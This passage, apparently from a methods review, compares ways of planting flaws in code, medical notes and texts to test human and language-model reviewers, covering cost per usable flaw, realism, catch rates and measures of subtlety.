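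The price of a bug mattered little because each repair attempt could cost up to $2. Claude repaired 802 of the 1,000 directly requested bugs but only 507 of the 1,000 rewrites. To get 507 successful repairs, the researchers would need about 630 directly requested bugs or 1,000 rewrites. The rewrites would cost about $108 more to produce, and the extra repair attempts could cost over $700.

In a review test, too, paying people to read the flawed work usually costs far more than producing it. The training results don't show which bugs work best in review tests, but they suggest that saving a few cents is a poor reason to choose a planter.

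### Costs in tokens

Newer studies count *tokens*, the pieces of text that providers charge for when a model reads or writes. *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several planting methods on the same files, allowing up to five attempts per file and stopping when one broke a test. It reports the average number of tokens each method needed to produce one bug. The ranges cover different planting models, and the last column assumes a price of $1 per million tokens.

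| Method | Tokens per bug | Cost at the assumed price |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 4,460–10,230 | 0.4–1.0 cents |
| Planter trained on reversed bug fixes | 17,450 | 1.7 cents |
| Rewrite | 34,920–62,820 | 3.5–6.3 cents |
| Accident while adding a feature (FeatAdd) | 2,290,000 | $2.29 |

Accidental bugs are a separate case because an agent has to design and build a feature in a whole project, and may still break nothing. Even so, $2.29 is less than three minutes of an expert's time at $50 an hour. Finding the agent's mistake and recording it afterwards may cost more.

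Token prices also differ between models. The trained planter in the table is a small model with 9 billion parameters, so its 17,450 tokens could cost less than 10,000 from a larger one. But that figure leaves out the cost of training it on 13,407 past fixes, so a trained planter makes sense only if the experimenter wants many bugs or can use one that someone else has trained.

The yield also depends on the model's settings. Chen and colleagues varied the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the share of usable bugs from 69.0 to 23.4 per cent. If each attempt costs the same, that nearly triples the cost per usable bug. They also had people reject trivial changes, such as replacing a function's code with an empty placeholder, and a token count doesn't include that labour.

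### Slower attempts, faster results

The formula applies to time as well as money. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) compared language models with mutmut, a tool that makes mutants using fixed rules. They used 542 short Python exercises, each with a few basic tests and a much larger hidden set. A mutant counted as a verified fault only if it passed all the basic tests and failed a hidden one.

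Showing the model the basic tests and asking for a bug they would miss worked best. On HumanEval, one of the two collections of exercises, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a verified fault 87.8 per cent of the time with this prompt, compared with 12.2 per cent when it couldn't see the tests. Only 4.4 per cent of mutmut's mutants counted as verified faults.

The researchers report running times for a smaller model, GPT 5.1 Codex Mini. It took 7 to 12 times as long as mutmut to produce each candidate but less time to produce each verified fault:

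| | Seconds per candidate | Yield | Seconds per verified fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, mutmut | 2.4 | 4.4% | 54.0 |
| HumanEval, GPT 5.1 Codex Mini | 29.7 | 81.1% | 36.6 |
| MBPP, mutmut | 2.4 | 5.7% | 41.9 |
| MBPP, GPT 5.1 Codex Mini | 16.4 | 73.0% | 22.5 |

The model took less time per verified fault, but Kiele and colleagues acknowledge that it costs more in fees. They describe rule-based tools as the cheapest overall.

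The result also depends on their strict definition of a usable bug. Yang and colleagues used a looser one, accepting any bug that broke an existing test. By that standard, the HumanEval mutants that failed a basic test would also count, and mutmut's yield would rise to 56 per cent. Mutmut would then need about 4 seconds per usable bug, and the model about 35. An experimenter should therefore decide what counts as usable before comparing planters.

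Telling a model why its attempt failed can be an easy way to raise a low yield. Without seeing the tests, Gemini needed about eight attempts per verified HumanEval fault. When the researchers allowed two retries and told it what had gone wrong, it needed fewer than three. When it could see the tests from the start, it needed only 1.1 attempts per fault even without retries, so retries could save few attempts, though they did help it find faults for more of the exercises.

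An automatic check can also discard good flaws. One of the researchers read the 65 Gemini mutants that had passed even the hidden tests and judged that 49 were real bugs. Reading such mutants takes a person's time, while generating a replacement takes only another request to the model. Recovering these bugs is worthwhile mainly when the experimenter wants flaws that are hard for tests to catch.

### What human planters cost

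We found no published wage or time for planting a flaw by hand, apart from the rough minimum of 17 minutes for chip designs mentioned earlier. McAleese and colleagues report that writing a code review takes about 50 minutes, but that figure is a better guide to the time needed for checking than for planting.

Published descriptions suggest that planting a usable flaw can take a while. For *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) had four medical students plant errors by hand in 244 real hospital notes. Each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, and the student had to write a justification. Two people then checked each note for details that could identify the patient, and a third settled any disagreements. Open-source code doesn't need this privacy check.

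Suppose two experts each earn $50 an hour. One takes 30 minutes to plant a flaw and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and the other takes 10 minutes to check each attempt. A usable flaw then costs ($25 + $8.33) ÷ 0.8, or about $42. If each attempt by a model costs 20 cents and the same expert checks them all, the model is cheaper as long as more than about 20 per cent of its attempts succeed. An automatic check that removed most of the failures first would lower that threshold.

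### A budget for 200 flaws

Suppose an experimenter wants 200 validated flaws in code and expects to keep 80 per cent of the candidates, so they need 250. Two experts will check each candidate that breaks a test, again at an assumed wage of $50 an hour. This is higher than the published rates: *GenAudit* (2024) reports an average of $25 for professional proofreaders and fact-checkers, and *ExpertQA* (2023) reports $15 plus bonuses for people with at least three years' work in their field.

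At Yang and colleagues' prices, 250 test-breaking rewrites cost $28. Installing ten projects costs about $74, assuming each takes eight minutes of a person's time. If people write the 250 flaws instead, at 30 minutes each, that work costs $6,250.

Checking time is harder to predict, so the table uses three published times for related work. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024), one person marked errors in a model's answer and another verified them, taking 6 minutes per case in total. The experts in *ExpertQA* needed about 14 minutes to assess each answer. The third time, fifty minutes for reviewing code, is probably too long for someone who already has the record of the flaw.

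| Minutes per expert per candidate | Cost of checking | Total if a model writes (checking's share) | Total if people write (checking's share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $2,500 | $2,602 (96%) | $8,824 (28%) |
| 14 | $5,833 | $5,935 (98%) | $12,157 (48%) |
| 50 | $20,833 | $20,935 (over 99%) | $27,157 (77%) |

When a model writes the flaws, expert checking makes up most of the cost, even at 6 minutes a check. When people write them at the same wage as the checkers, checking costs more than writing only if the two checkers together spend longer on a candidate than the planter did. If the tests alone could validate the flaws, 200 rewrites would cost about $100, including installation. The budget therefore depends most on how much expert checking the flaws need.

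In fields without tests, experts may have to read every attempt. With a yield of 50 per cent, that would mean 400 attempts, and having two experts spend 14 minutes each on every one would cost $9,333. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this kind of full check in *MedErrBench*, which covers medical errors in English, Chinese and Arabic. They used language models to turn exam questions into clinical notes and replaced the right answer with a wrong one. Researchers who spoke each language checked the results first, then two clinicians reviewed every item. The clinicians found problems in roughly 5 to 12 per cent of items, depending on the language. Many were wrong labels or unusual units of measurement that they could correct, so not every problem meant a lost item. But if only one item in 20 has a problem, the experimenter pays each clinician to read 20 items to find it.

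Because expert time is expensive, a planter whose flaws pass the expert check more often can be worth a much higher price. In the 14-minute example, if experts accepted 95 per cent of flaws instead of 80, the experimenter would need about 211 candidates instead of 250 and would save $921. The experimenter could therefore pay over $4 more for each candidate and still break even.

Skipping the expert check saves less than it appears to, because reviewers then spend time on invalid flaws, which can't measure anything. If 40 of the 200 flaws are invalid and each review takes fifty minutes, every reviewer who reads the full set spends $1,667 worth of time on invalid flaws. With four reviewers, the waste is $6,667, more than the $5,833 the check would have cost.

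## How varied and how realistic the flaws are

Experimenters usually plant flaws to learn how well reviewers would catch natural errors. This works only if the flaws cover the kinds of error reviewers will meet and are about as hard to catch as those errors. The *variety* of a set of flaws is how widely it is spread across kinds of error, and its *realism* is how closely it resembles natural errors. Increasing variety can reduce realism. For example, if half of a project's natural bugs are logic errors, a planted set with equal numbers of ten types of bug is more varied than the natural bugs but less realistic.

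Realism also depends on whose errors the reviewer will face. A reviewer who checks code written by a language model needs planted flaws that resemble the model's mistakes, which may differ from a human programmer's.

### What to compare

Researchers compare planted and natural errors in four main ways. They sort both into types, measure the size and location of each change, ask people whether an error looks natural, or give both kinds to the same reviewers and compare how often they catch each.

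For types, a simple measure adds up the differences between the two sets:

mismatch = ½ × sum over all types of |share of planted flaws − share of natural errors|

The mismatch is the share of planted flaws that would have to change type for the planted set to match the natural one. Suppose 80 per cent of the planted bugs are logic errors and 20 per cent mishandle data, while 50 per cent of the natural bugs are logic errors, 30 per cent mishandle data and 20 per cent call functions that have since changed. The shares differ by 30, 10 and 20 percentage points, and the mismatch is half the sum of these differences, or 30 per cent.

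For a review test, the comparison of catch rates matters most, and a flaw can look natural and still fail that comparison. In the bill-splitting function, a programmer could easily type `<=` instead of `<`, but the existing test would fail and the programmer would fix the slip before asking for a review. A natural error that reaches a reviewer has already got past the programmer and the programmer's own checks. Planted bugs are usually accepted only if they break an existing test, which selects bugs that a careful programmer would have found without a reviewer.

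### Types of error

Sonwane and colleagues compared the types of bug in five collections. Two came from programmers' work. SWE-bench Verified contains real problems that engineers have confirmed are solvable, and R2E-Gym contains bugs made by undoing programmers' past changes. The other three were Yang and colleagues' planted bugs, bugs that Claude Sonnet 4 planted on request (BugInstruct), and bugs that it caused by accident while adding features (FeatAdd). A language model summarised bugs from all five, merged the summaries into ten types and assigned each bug to one.

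Yang and colleagues' bugs were heavily concentrated in faulty logic and conditions, while the requested bugs were concentrated in stored or copied data. The accidental bugs were spread most evenly across types, much like those in the two collections from programmers. This is some evidence that accidental bugs cover a more natural range than requested ones. But the requested bugs followed the suggestions in their prompt, so a different prompt could have produced a different mixture.

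The labels are also open to doubt. Sonwane and colleagues give an example of an accidental bug for most types. The example for wrongly copied or altered data is a failing test whose message contains congratulations on improving a colour contrast and a request to update the stored values. In another example, the agent added a module to a library, and a test failed because it checked for the old list of modules. Programmers forget to update tests, so these accidents are realistic. But neither change is necessarily wrong, and a reviewer has no reason to report it as an error.

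In *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured variety mechanically. They had several tools and language models make mutants of Java programs, then counted the new types of syntax element, such as a function call or a loop, that the mutants introduced. Major, a tool that follows fixed rules, introduced 2 new types. LEAM, a smaller model trained on past bugs and their fixes, introduced 21, and the best language models introduced 49. This is good evidence that models write more varied code than rules do, though a model can write the same off-by-one error with many different syntax elements.

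### Size, place and density

Changes of very different sizes can contain the same mistake. Sonwane and colleagues report these averages:

| Collection | Tokens in the change | Files changed | Net lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 394 | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| R2E-Gym | 353 | 2.6 | 36.0 |
| Yang and colleagues' bugs | 598 | 1.2 | −3.2 |
| Requested bugs | 435 | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| Accidental bugs | 4,376 | 4.2 | 415.9 |

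The reported bug sizes are not directly comparable because they measure different things. The requested bugs look close in size to the natural ones in SWE-bench Verified, and the accidental bugs look 11 times as large. The figure for accidental bugs measures the whole feature that the agent added, while the figure for SWE-bench Verified measures the programmer's repair. About half of the lines the agent added are documentation and about half of the files are new, so the mistake may occupy only one line. A fair comparison would use the smallest repair for each bug.

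The size of the whole change still matters in some review tests. If reviewers see only what a programmer has changed, an error among 400 new lines is probably harder to find than the same error among 12. Accidental bugs have an advantage in these tests because they come with a whole feature, so the reviewer also has a realistic amount of correct code to read.

Mutants made by fixed rules usually make only tiny changes to a program. Wang and colleagues found that almost 70 per cent of Major's mutants differed from the original by a single edit to the program's syntax, compared with 38 per cent for one of the methods that used a language model.

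Their experiment cannot show whether any planter chooses realistic places for flaws, because they confined every planter to the code around a known real bug. In practice the planter often chooses the place, and Jasper and colleagues warn that engineers favour the familiar parts of a design, so the chosen places may be unrepresentative.

Planted errors can also be unrealistically close together. For *CLFEC*, Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a proofreading test from Chinese texts on current affairs, finance, law and medicine. They first looked for natural errors by running three commercial proofreading products on 4 million characters and having people check more than 16,000 suspected errors. In professional texts, the products found an average of 4.06 confirmed errors per 10,000 characters, too few to build a test from. They found 13.62 in informal online writing, but there was no authoritative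 text to check the corrections against. The researchers therefore planted errors in clean professional texts, and the finished collection has 48.94 errors per 10,000 characters.

That is 12 times the density in the professional texts, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The products surely missed some errors, the count left out punctuation, and editors had corrected the texts before publication, so a draft would have more errors. Even so, a proofreader who finds an error in every paragraph may read more suspiciously than one who rarely finds any, so a catch rate measured on such dense material may overstate what proofreaders catch in ordinary work.

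### Asking people whether an error looks natural

Kai and colleagues also tested whether people could tell their planted errors from real ones. They took 200 planted errors and 200 real ones, and each set had 50 errors in words, 50 in grammar, 50 in punctuation and 50 in facts. Two people independently judged whether each error looked natural or artificial.

| | First judge | Second judge | Agreement |
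|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors judged natural | 71.5% | 71.5% | 84% |
| Real errors judged natural | 89.5% | 79.5% | 80% |

The 71.5 per cent means little without the second row, because the judges also called some real errors artificial. Even perfect imitations would not have scored 100 per cent. The rows differ by 18 points for the first judge and 8 for the second.

The table also shows how often the judges were right. The first judge recognised 89.5 per cent of the real errors and 28.5 per cent of the planted ones, an average of 59 per cent. The second averaged 54 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so by this standard the planted errors look very natural.

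However, the two judges may not have been good at the task. They agreed on whether a real error looked real 80 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 73 per cent or so expected if each had labelled the errors at random at the same overall rates. Their judgements are therefore weak evidence. An experimenter who copies this design should use more judges and choose people who often correct such texts.

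Using equal numbers of each type was sensible, because otherwise the judges might have responded to an unusual number of punctuation errors rather than to the errors themselves. But it means that an unrealistic mixture of types would not show in the ratings.

### Whether the same tests fail

For code, experimenters can compare how planted and real bugs behave instead of how they look. Wang and colleagues used 851 real Java bugs, each with a corrected version and at least one test that exposes the bug. Each planter made mutants of the corrected versions, and the researchers checked which tests failed on each mutant. They call a mutant *coupled* to the real bug if at least one test fails on both.

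Coupling is a generous standard. Suppose that one test exposes the real bug, and a mutant makes the function crash whenever anything calls it. Nine tests now fail, including that one, so the mutant counts as coupled even though it is nothing like the bug. The researchers therefore also calculate a similarity score, known as the Ochiai coefficient:

similarity = tests that fail on both ÷ √(tests that fail on the mutant × tests that fail on the real bug)

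The crashing mutant scores 1 ÷ √(9 × 1), or 33 per cent. A mutant that fails exactly the same tests as the real bug scores 100 per cent.

The table gives results for two rule-based tools, three ways of instructing GPT-4o, and a small open model. A real bug counts as matched if the tests that expose it also detect at least one of the planter's mutants.

| Planter | Real bugs matched | Average similarity | Mutants coupled | Mutants that compile |
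|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT (rules) | 40.1% | 23.0% | 23.5% | 100% |
| Major (rules) | 66.9% | 35.5% | 38.9% | 97% |
| GPT-4o, BugFarm prompt | 58.6% | 17.7% | 47.9% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o, LLMorpheus prompt | 68.5% | 24.1% | 51.7% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues' prompt | 89.9% | 56.2% | 50.6% | 76.4% |
| StarChat, Wang and colleagues' prompt | 38.5% | 21.7% | 34.0% | 16.4% |

The best results come from a language model, but language models don't always produce realistic flaws. With the BugFarm prompt, GPT-4o matched fewer real bugs than Major. The prompt by Wang and colleagues includes six examples of real bugs from another collection, which may have helped. It also produced about 32,000 mutants, compared with 13,000 for BugFarm and 20,000 for LLMorpheus, and extra mutants give a planter more chances to match a bug. The number of mutants can't be the whole explanation, because adding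 mutants doesn't in itself raise the average similarity, and PIT matched only 40.1 per cent of the bugs with over 340,000 mutants.

Some of the bugs may also have been in GPT-4o's training data. Most came from Defects4J, an old and widely used collection, and a model that has memorized a bug can reproduce it. To guard against this, the researchers included 246 bugs from programming contests held after most of the models' training. The table combines the two sources.

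These measures work well for judging a set of tests. They are less useful for judging a person or model reading the code, because two bugs that fail the same test can differ greatly in how easy they are to spot by reading.

### Whether they are equally hard to repair

Sonwane and colleagues had three models try to repair bugs from each collection, using the same set of tools. The solve rates were:

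| Collection | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 66.9% | 65.7% | 29.3% |
| R2E-Gym | 63.5% | 68.7% | 32.8% |
| Yang and colleagues' bugs | 65.9% | 77.5% | 29.4% |
| Requested bugs | 54.6% | 67.8% | 13.4% |
| Accidental bugs | 41.4% | 53.4% | 18.5% |

The researchers describe the accidental bugs as the hardest for all three models, but in their own results GPT-4o repaired 18.5 per cent of the accidental bugs and only 13.4 per cent of the requested ones. The order of difficulty therefore depends on the model, and an experimenter can't assume that one model's order holds for another.

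Greater difficulty is not evidence of realism either. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired about two thirds of the bugs in the two collections from programmers. Its solve rate was 9 to 12 points lower for requested bugs and 22 to 26 points lower for accidental ones. GPT-5's solve rate for requested bugs was within about 2 points of its rate for the programmers' bugs, while its rate for accidental bugs was 12 to 15 points lower. The accidental bugs were the closer match only for GPT-4o. Overall, the accidental bugs are closer to the programmers' bugs by the measure of types, but the requested bugs are mostly closer in solve rate.

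Part of the difference may come from the descriptions the solvers received. People had checked that the problems in SWE-bench Verified were solvable. For the accidental bugs, a language model wrote the descriptions from the output of the failed tests, and some of them are vague. One contains only the statement that some examples in the documentation seem to have trouble with imports. A solver can fail on such a bug because the description doesn't make clear what to repair.

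Sonwane and colleagues also treat usefulness in training as a sign of realism. They took a model with 32 billion parameters that already repaired 49.9 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and trained it further on about 1,200 successful repairs for each kind of bug. Repairs of accidental bugs raised the score to 51.9 per cent, those from R2E-Gym to 50.7, and those of Yang and colleagues' bugs to 50.5. Repairs of requested bugs left it at 49.9. The differences are small, and the same training on accidental bugs did not improve a model with 14 billion parameters. Accidental bugs may also help the larger model because they are hard, whether or not they are realistic.

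### Whether reviewers miss them equally often

Mahmud made the most direct comparison of catch rates. For 42 of his circuit designs, he had both a language model's natural bug and a mutant made by applying a fixed rule to the correct version. The same twelve models reviewed the natural bugs, the mutants and the correct versions.

They missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6 per cent) and 9 of 504 mutants (1.8 per cent). A team that tested its reviewers on the mutants would therefore underestimate the number of bugs they will miss by a factor of three, even though the catch rates, 94.4 and 98.2 per cent, look similar.

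The models wrongly rejected correct versions about equally often in both parts of the experiment, 22 per cent of the time in one and 21 in the other, so a greater tendency to report flaws doesn't explain the difference between the miss rates for natural bugs and mutants. Without Llama 3.3 70B, which missed 9 natural bugs and 4 mutants, the rates are still 4.1 and 1.1 per cent, so one poor reviewer doesn't explain the difference either. Ten of the twelve models missed more natural bugs than mutants, one missed the same number of each, and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one mutant and no natural bugs.

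The result is still less certain than the total of 1,008 reviews suggests. Mahmud's significance test treats every review as independent, but all the reviewers saw the same 42 pairs of bugs, so one difficult bug could account for up to 12 misses. A few unusually hard natural bugs could therefore produce much of the difference.

Mahmud suggests that mutants are easier to catch because they change one visible symbol, while a model's natural bug sits in model-written code that looks right. That is plausible, but the surrounding code also differs. The mutants are almost exact copies of published reference solutions, which he acknowledges may be in the reviewers' training data. A reviewer that has memorized a solution may notice one altered symbol. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by planting mutants in correct modules written by a model.

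The choice of rules also affects the result. In the full set of 50 mutants, the reviewers missed only 10 times in 600 attempts, and 6 of those misses involved one rule, which swaps the two outcomes of a conditional expression. They missed these mutants 5 per cent of the time, close to the 5.6 per cent for natural bugs. They missed none of the mutants with a swapped logical operator. An experimenter could therefore make mutants look as hard as natural bugs by using only the rule that swaps outcomes, but they would all contain the same kind of mistake.

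### Planting the errors that a check looks for

Planted flaws are particularly misleading when their designer also has the reviewer's checklist. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) studies a system that answers questions about a database. A language model writes a query in SQL, a standard database language, and explains the result in prose. The system then gives the answer a confidence score and withholds any answer that scores below 0.60. The score depends on whether five attempts at the question agree, and on checks for particular faults, such as a table that doesn't exist or a number that isn't in the results.

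The researchers planted eight kinds of error from this checklist, 60 of each, in answers that were labelled correct. If the error was in the query, they ran the altered query and had the model rewrite its explanation from the new results so that it matched the data. Fixed rules check for four of the kinds, and a second language model, the *judge*, checks for the other four.

The system was already withholding many correct answers, so the share of flawed answers it withheld is misleading without a control:

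| Error | Withheld before planting | Withheld after planting | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four kinds checked by fixed rules | 35–40% | 100% | 60–65 points |
| Wrong period of time | 41.7% | 90.0% | 48.3 points |
| Different question answered | 33.3% | 75.0% | 41.7 points |
| Wrong calculation, such as a sum for an average | 38.3% | 75.0% | 36.7 points |
| Part of the question ignored | 33.3% | 70.0% | 36.7 points |

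For natural errors, the system withheld 43.7 per cent of the model's own wrong answers and 35.7 per cent of its correct ones, a difference of only 8 points.

Venkat and Anjali also adjust for this by counting only answers that the system had not already withheld. Planting an error of one of the four kinds that the judge checks caused the system to withhold 70 to 91 per cent of these answers. A rough equivalent for natural errors assumes that, without their errors, the wrong answers would have been withheld at the same rate as the correct ones. On that assumption, 64.3 per cent of the wrong answers would not have been withheld, and the errors caused the system to withhold 8 of those 64.3 points, or about 12 per cent.

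An unrealistic mixture of types is the obvious explanation, and an experimenter can check it. The overall catch rate is an average weighted by how common each type is:

overall catch rate = sum over all types of (share of errors of that type × catch rate for that type)

If the planted set contains equal numbers of each type, the experimenter can weight each type by its share of natural errors and recalculate the rate. That cannot close the gap here, because the system withheld at least 70 per cent of every planted type, so no mixture of the eight could average 43.7 per cent. The natural errors must include other kinds, or be harder to detect than planted errors of the same kind, or both.

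The system's useful warnings were rare on natural answers, which suggests that other kinds of flaw were common. When the judge reported that an answer addressed the wrong question, the answer was right only 32.5 per cent of the time, but such warnings appeared on at most 5.5 per cent of answers. The model also seldom invented tables, so even a perfect check for them could catch few errors.

The labels for the natural answers came from another language model, and mistakes in them would make right and wrong answers look more alike. When the researchers relabelled the same answers with a revised labeller, 114 changed from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. The true difference could therefore be somewhat larger than 8 points. On a second set of questions, though, the system withheld 54.8 per cent of wrong answers and 49.0 per cent of correct ones, a difference of only about 6 points.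 Venkat and Anjali conclude that results on planted errors overstate how well systems detect errors in real use, and that results on natural errors should appear beside them.

### Bugs that people planted and bugs that people had caught

The studies above cover flaws planted by rules or with the help of models. For flaws planted by people, the main evidence is McAleese and colleagues' comparison of bugs planted by their contractors with natural bugs in ChatGPT's code. The planted bugs were more severe on average, and human reviewers did worse on them.

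The way both sets of bugs were selected makes the planted bugs look harder, so the comparison doesn't show that people plant harder bugs than ChatGPT makes by accident. An earlier reviewer had already noticed and clearly described every natural bug, so the collection left out the bugs that people miss. OpenAI collected the planted bugs adversarially, which favored bugs that are hard to catch.

The measure of difficulty adds to the problem. The researchers compared how often raters judged a person's review to be comprehensive, meaning that it missed no clear and severe problem. A review could miss a mild bug and still be comprehensive, so planted bugs could score as harder simply because they were more severe.

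Natural errors can also be very hard to find. In a separate experiment, McAleese and colleagues sampled many ChatGPT solutions to difficult contest problems and showed contractors pairs in which one solution passed the tests and the other failed. With enough sampling, they found pairs that the contractors struggled to tell apart. An early critic could not spot the bugs either, and its reviews did not significantly help the contractors.

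The choice of bugs also changed the size of the paper's main result. Raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones more than 80 per cent of the time on code with planted bugs, and 63 per cent of the time on code with natural bugs. The planted bugs exaggerated CriticGPT's lead but did not change which reviewer came out ahead. An experimenter who only needs to know which of two reviewers is better may therefore be able to tolerate some lack of realism, though one example is not enough to rely on.

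### Human and model planters compared directly

Direct evidence is limited because none of these studies had people and models plant flaws in the same work and then tested the same reviewers on both sets.

Kai and colleagues came closest to comparing human and model planters, though they did not intend to. A language model planted their errors in words, punctuation and facts, but people planted the grammatical errors because the model's attempts were too hard to control. This suggests that people are still better at planting errors that must fit a narrow description, at least for Chinese grammar and the models used in the study. But the published ratings of naturalness combine all four types of error, so they don't show whether the human or model errors were more realistic. Separate ratings would not settle this either, because grammatical errors may look more or less natural than punctuation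 errors regardless of who plants them.

Mahmud's collection includes 17 faults that engineers planted by hand and 97 natural errors by models. The reviewers did worse on the group with hand-planted faults, but he points out that the designs in that group are also longer, averaging 49 lines compared with about 25 for the rest. The scores also count wrong rejections of correct modules, which were most common on those longer designs. Even if the designs were alike, the comparison would not provide evidence about flaws planted by models, because the models' errors in the other group are natural.

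The arguments for having people or language models plant flaws rest on separate studies, which used different kinds of work, reviewers and rules for deciding which flaws to keep. McAleese and colleagues expected that training models to plant bugs would produce errors closer to those models make naturally, but they left this to future work. Their idea is reasonable for reviewing code that a model wrote, but it gives no reason to expect a model to imitate the mistakes of a psychologist or a circuit designer.

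To compare people and language models directly, an experimenter would give both the same pieces of work and the same brief, ask for the same number of flaws of each type, and apply the same validity checks. If possible, the experimenter would also include natural errors from the same pieces. Each reviewer would see only one version of each piece, and the experimenter would compare catch rates for each type of flaw. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 60 and 70 per cent, at the 5 per cent significance level, the experimenter would need about 350 independent reviews of the flaws planted by people and another 350 of those planted by models. Several reviews of the same flaw are not independent, so 35 flaws with ten reviewers each would not be enough.

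## Measuring how subtle a flaw is

Comparing catch rates can take hundreds of reviews, so experimenters often grade the subtlety of their flaws more cheaply. Subtlety depends on the reviewer, and the only direct measurement is to give the flaw to suitable reviewers and count how many catch it. Every method, including that one, also responds to things other than subtlety:

| Method | What the experimenter records | What else affects the result |
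|---|---|---|
| Planter's own label | How hard the planter expects the flaw to be to find | The planter's knowledge of where it is |
| Independent rating | How hard someone else thinks it would be | The rater's expertise, and the flaw's severity |
| Classifier trained on human labels | The label that a person would probably give | Whatever those labels measured, such as repair time |
| Catch rate in a pilot | The share of reviewers who identify the flaw | Missing knowledge, instructions and readiness to complain |
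| Time to discovery | Minutes until a reviewer names the flaw | Reading speed, and the flaw's position in the work |
| Change in a grade | The gap between marks for clean and flawed copies | Severity, the marking scheme and inconsistent marking |

### Predicting difficulty in advance

Whoever plants a flaw can rate its subtlety with almost no effort, but someone who knows where a flaw is can't easily imagine looking for it. For instance, most of the errors GPT-5 wrote for *FLAWS* were easier to find than the prompt required.

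Exam questions offer better evidence on how well anyone can predict difficulty, because students' answers show how hard each question was. Exam designers normally rely on *field testing*. They put new questions in a real exam without counting them towards students' scores, then analyse the answers (*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, 2025).

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, tested whether language models could predict the results from the text alone. They used 1,443 multiple-choice questions from a college admission test, each already graded as easy, medium or hard. With its best settings, GPT-4.1 chose the right level for 61.8 per cent of the 217 questions they held back for testing. Calling every question easy would have been right for about 35 per cent. A much smaller model that they trained on graded questions reached 63.1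 per cent.

More capable models did worse. GPT-5.4 was right only 37.3 per cent of the time because it rated almost everything easy. It rated 57 per cent of the hard questions as easy and under 5 per cent as hard. The researchers suggest that this may be a "curse of knowledge", in which a model that finds a question easy fails to see why students would struggle. Telling GPT-5 to respond as a weak student raised its accuracy from 37.7 to only 49.0 per cent. A strong model may make the same mistake when it plants a flaw and guesses how well a weaker reviewer will do.

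GPT-5.4's labels still contained some information about which questions were harder. Their rank correlation with the true levels was 0.40, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) warns of the reverse problem, in which a model gets the average difficulty about right but puts questions in the wrong order. An experimenter needs the right order to divide flaws into an easier and a harder half, and the right level to choose flaws that half of reviewers will catch.

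Wang, Jiao and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that estimated difficulty from the answers of 65 language models. The estimates correlated at only 0.35 with difficulty for students, so a pilot with models may be a poor guide to which flaws people will miss. More encouragingly, researchers used eight features of 263 mathematics questions, such as the number of reasoning steps, to predict which of three difficulty levels each question belonged to, with 80.6 per cent accuracy. A planter could record similar features, such as how many separate passages a reviewer has to compare to see the error, but would need a pilot to find out whether they predict catch rates.

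Models are not much better at judging what they themselves find hard. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. In one version of the task, the models also rated each item's difficulty from 1 to 5. These ratings correlated with the models' errors at only 0.18 to 0.31.

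None of these experiments used planted flaws or tested human raters, who may predict difficulty better.

### SWE-smith's difficulty classifier

To grade the bugs in SWE-smith, Yang and colleagues trained a classifier with 32 billion parameters to predict how long a repair should take, given a description of the problem and the correct repair. They trained it on 1,699 real software problems from SWE-bench that human annotators, usually three per problem, had sorted into bands by expected repair time. Few problems were in the longest band, so the researchers merged it with the next longest, leaving three bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, and over an hour.

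On the fifth of the problems held back for testing, the classifier was right 75.3 per cent of the time and never off by more than one band. Always choosing the middle band would have been right about 53.5 per cent of the time. The researchers gave the three bands scores of 1, 5 and 9 and averaged the scores for each collection, using a sample of 1,000 planted bugs of each kind:

| Collection | Average score | Share rated over an hour |
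|---|---|---|
| Direct request (LM Modify) | 3.30 | 2% |
| Fixed rules | 3.60 | 2% |
| Reversed past change (PR Mirror) | 4.88 | 18% |
| Rewrite from a description (LM Rewrite) | 5.27 | 14% |
| Several planted bugs combined | 5.72 | 23% |
| SWE-bench | 5.01 | 19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.96 | 9% |

Planted bugs average about 4.1 when each kind is weighted by its share of the whole collection. This is close to SWE-bench Verified and clearly below SWE-bench's 5.01. The paper's main text gives a range of 5.27 to 5.72 for planted bugs and calls it comparable to SWE-bench, but that range covers only rewrites and combined bugs.

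Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success at repairing the bugs partly supports the ratings. Out of 1,000 attempts at each kind, it repaired 802 directly requested bugs, 745 made by fixed rules, 557 reversed changes and 507 rewrites. This order matches the classifier's. However, an appendix gives 605 for the directly requested bugs, which would make the rule-based bugs the easiest to repair.

The main problem with using these scores for a review test is that they measure how hard a flaw is to fix, not how hard it is to notice. The classifier sees a description of the problem and its solution, and a reviewer sees neither. When the researchers inspected some of the directly requested bugs, they found that most were simple assignment mistakes, such as swapping two variables' values. A programmer with a good bug report could fix that in a minute, but someone reading the code could easily miss it. To build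 a classifier for subtlety, an experimenter would first have to measure catch rates for a large number of flaws, then train the classifier on them.

### From a catch rate to a difficulty

A catch rate depends on both the flaw and the reviewers. The *Rasch model*, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes as a foundation of the statistical theory of tests, separates the two:

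P(catch) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

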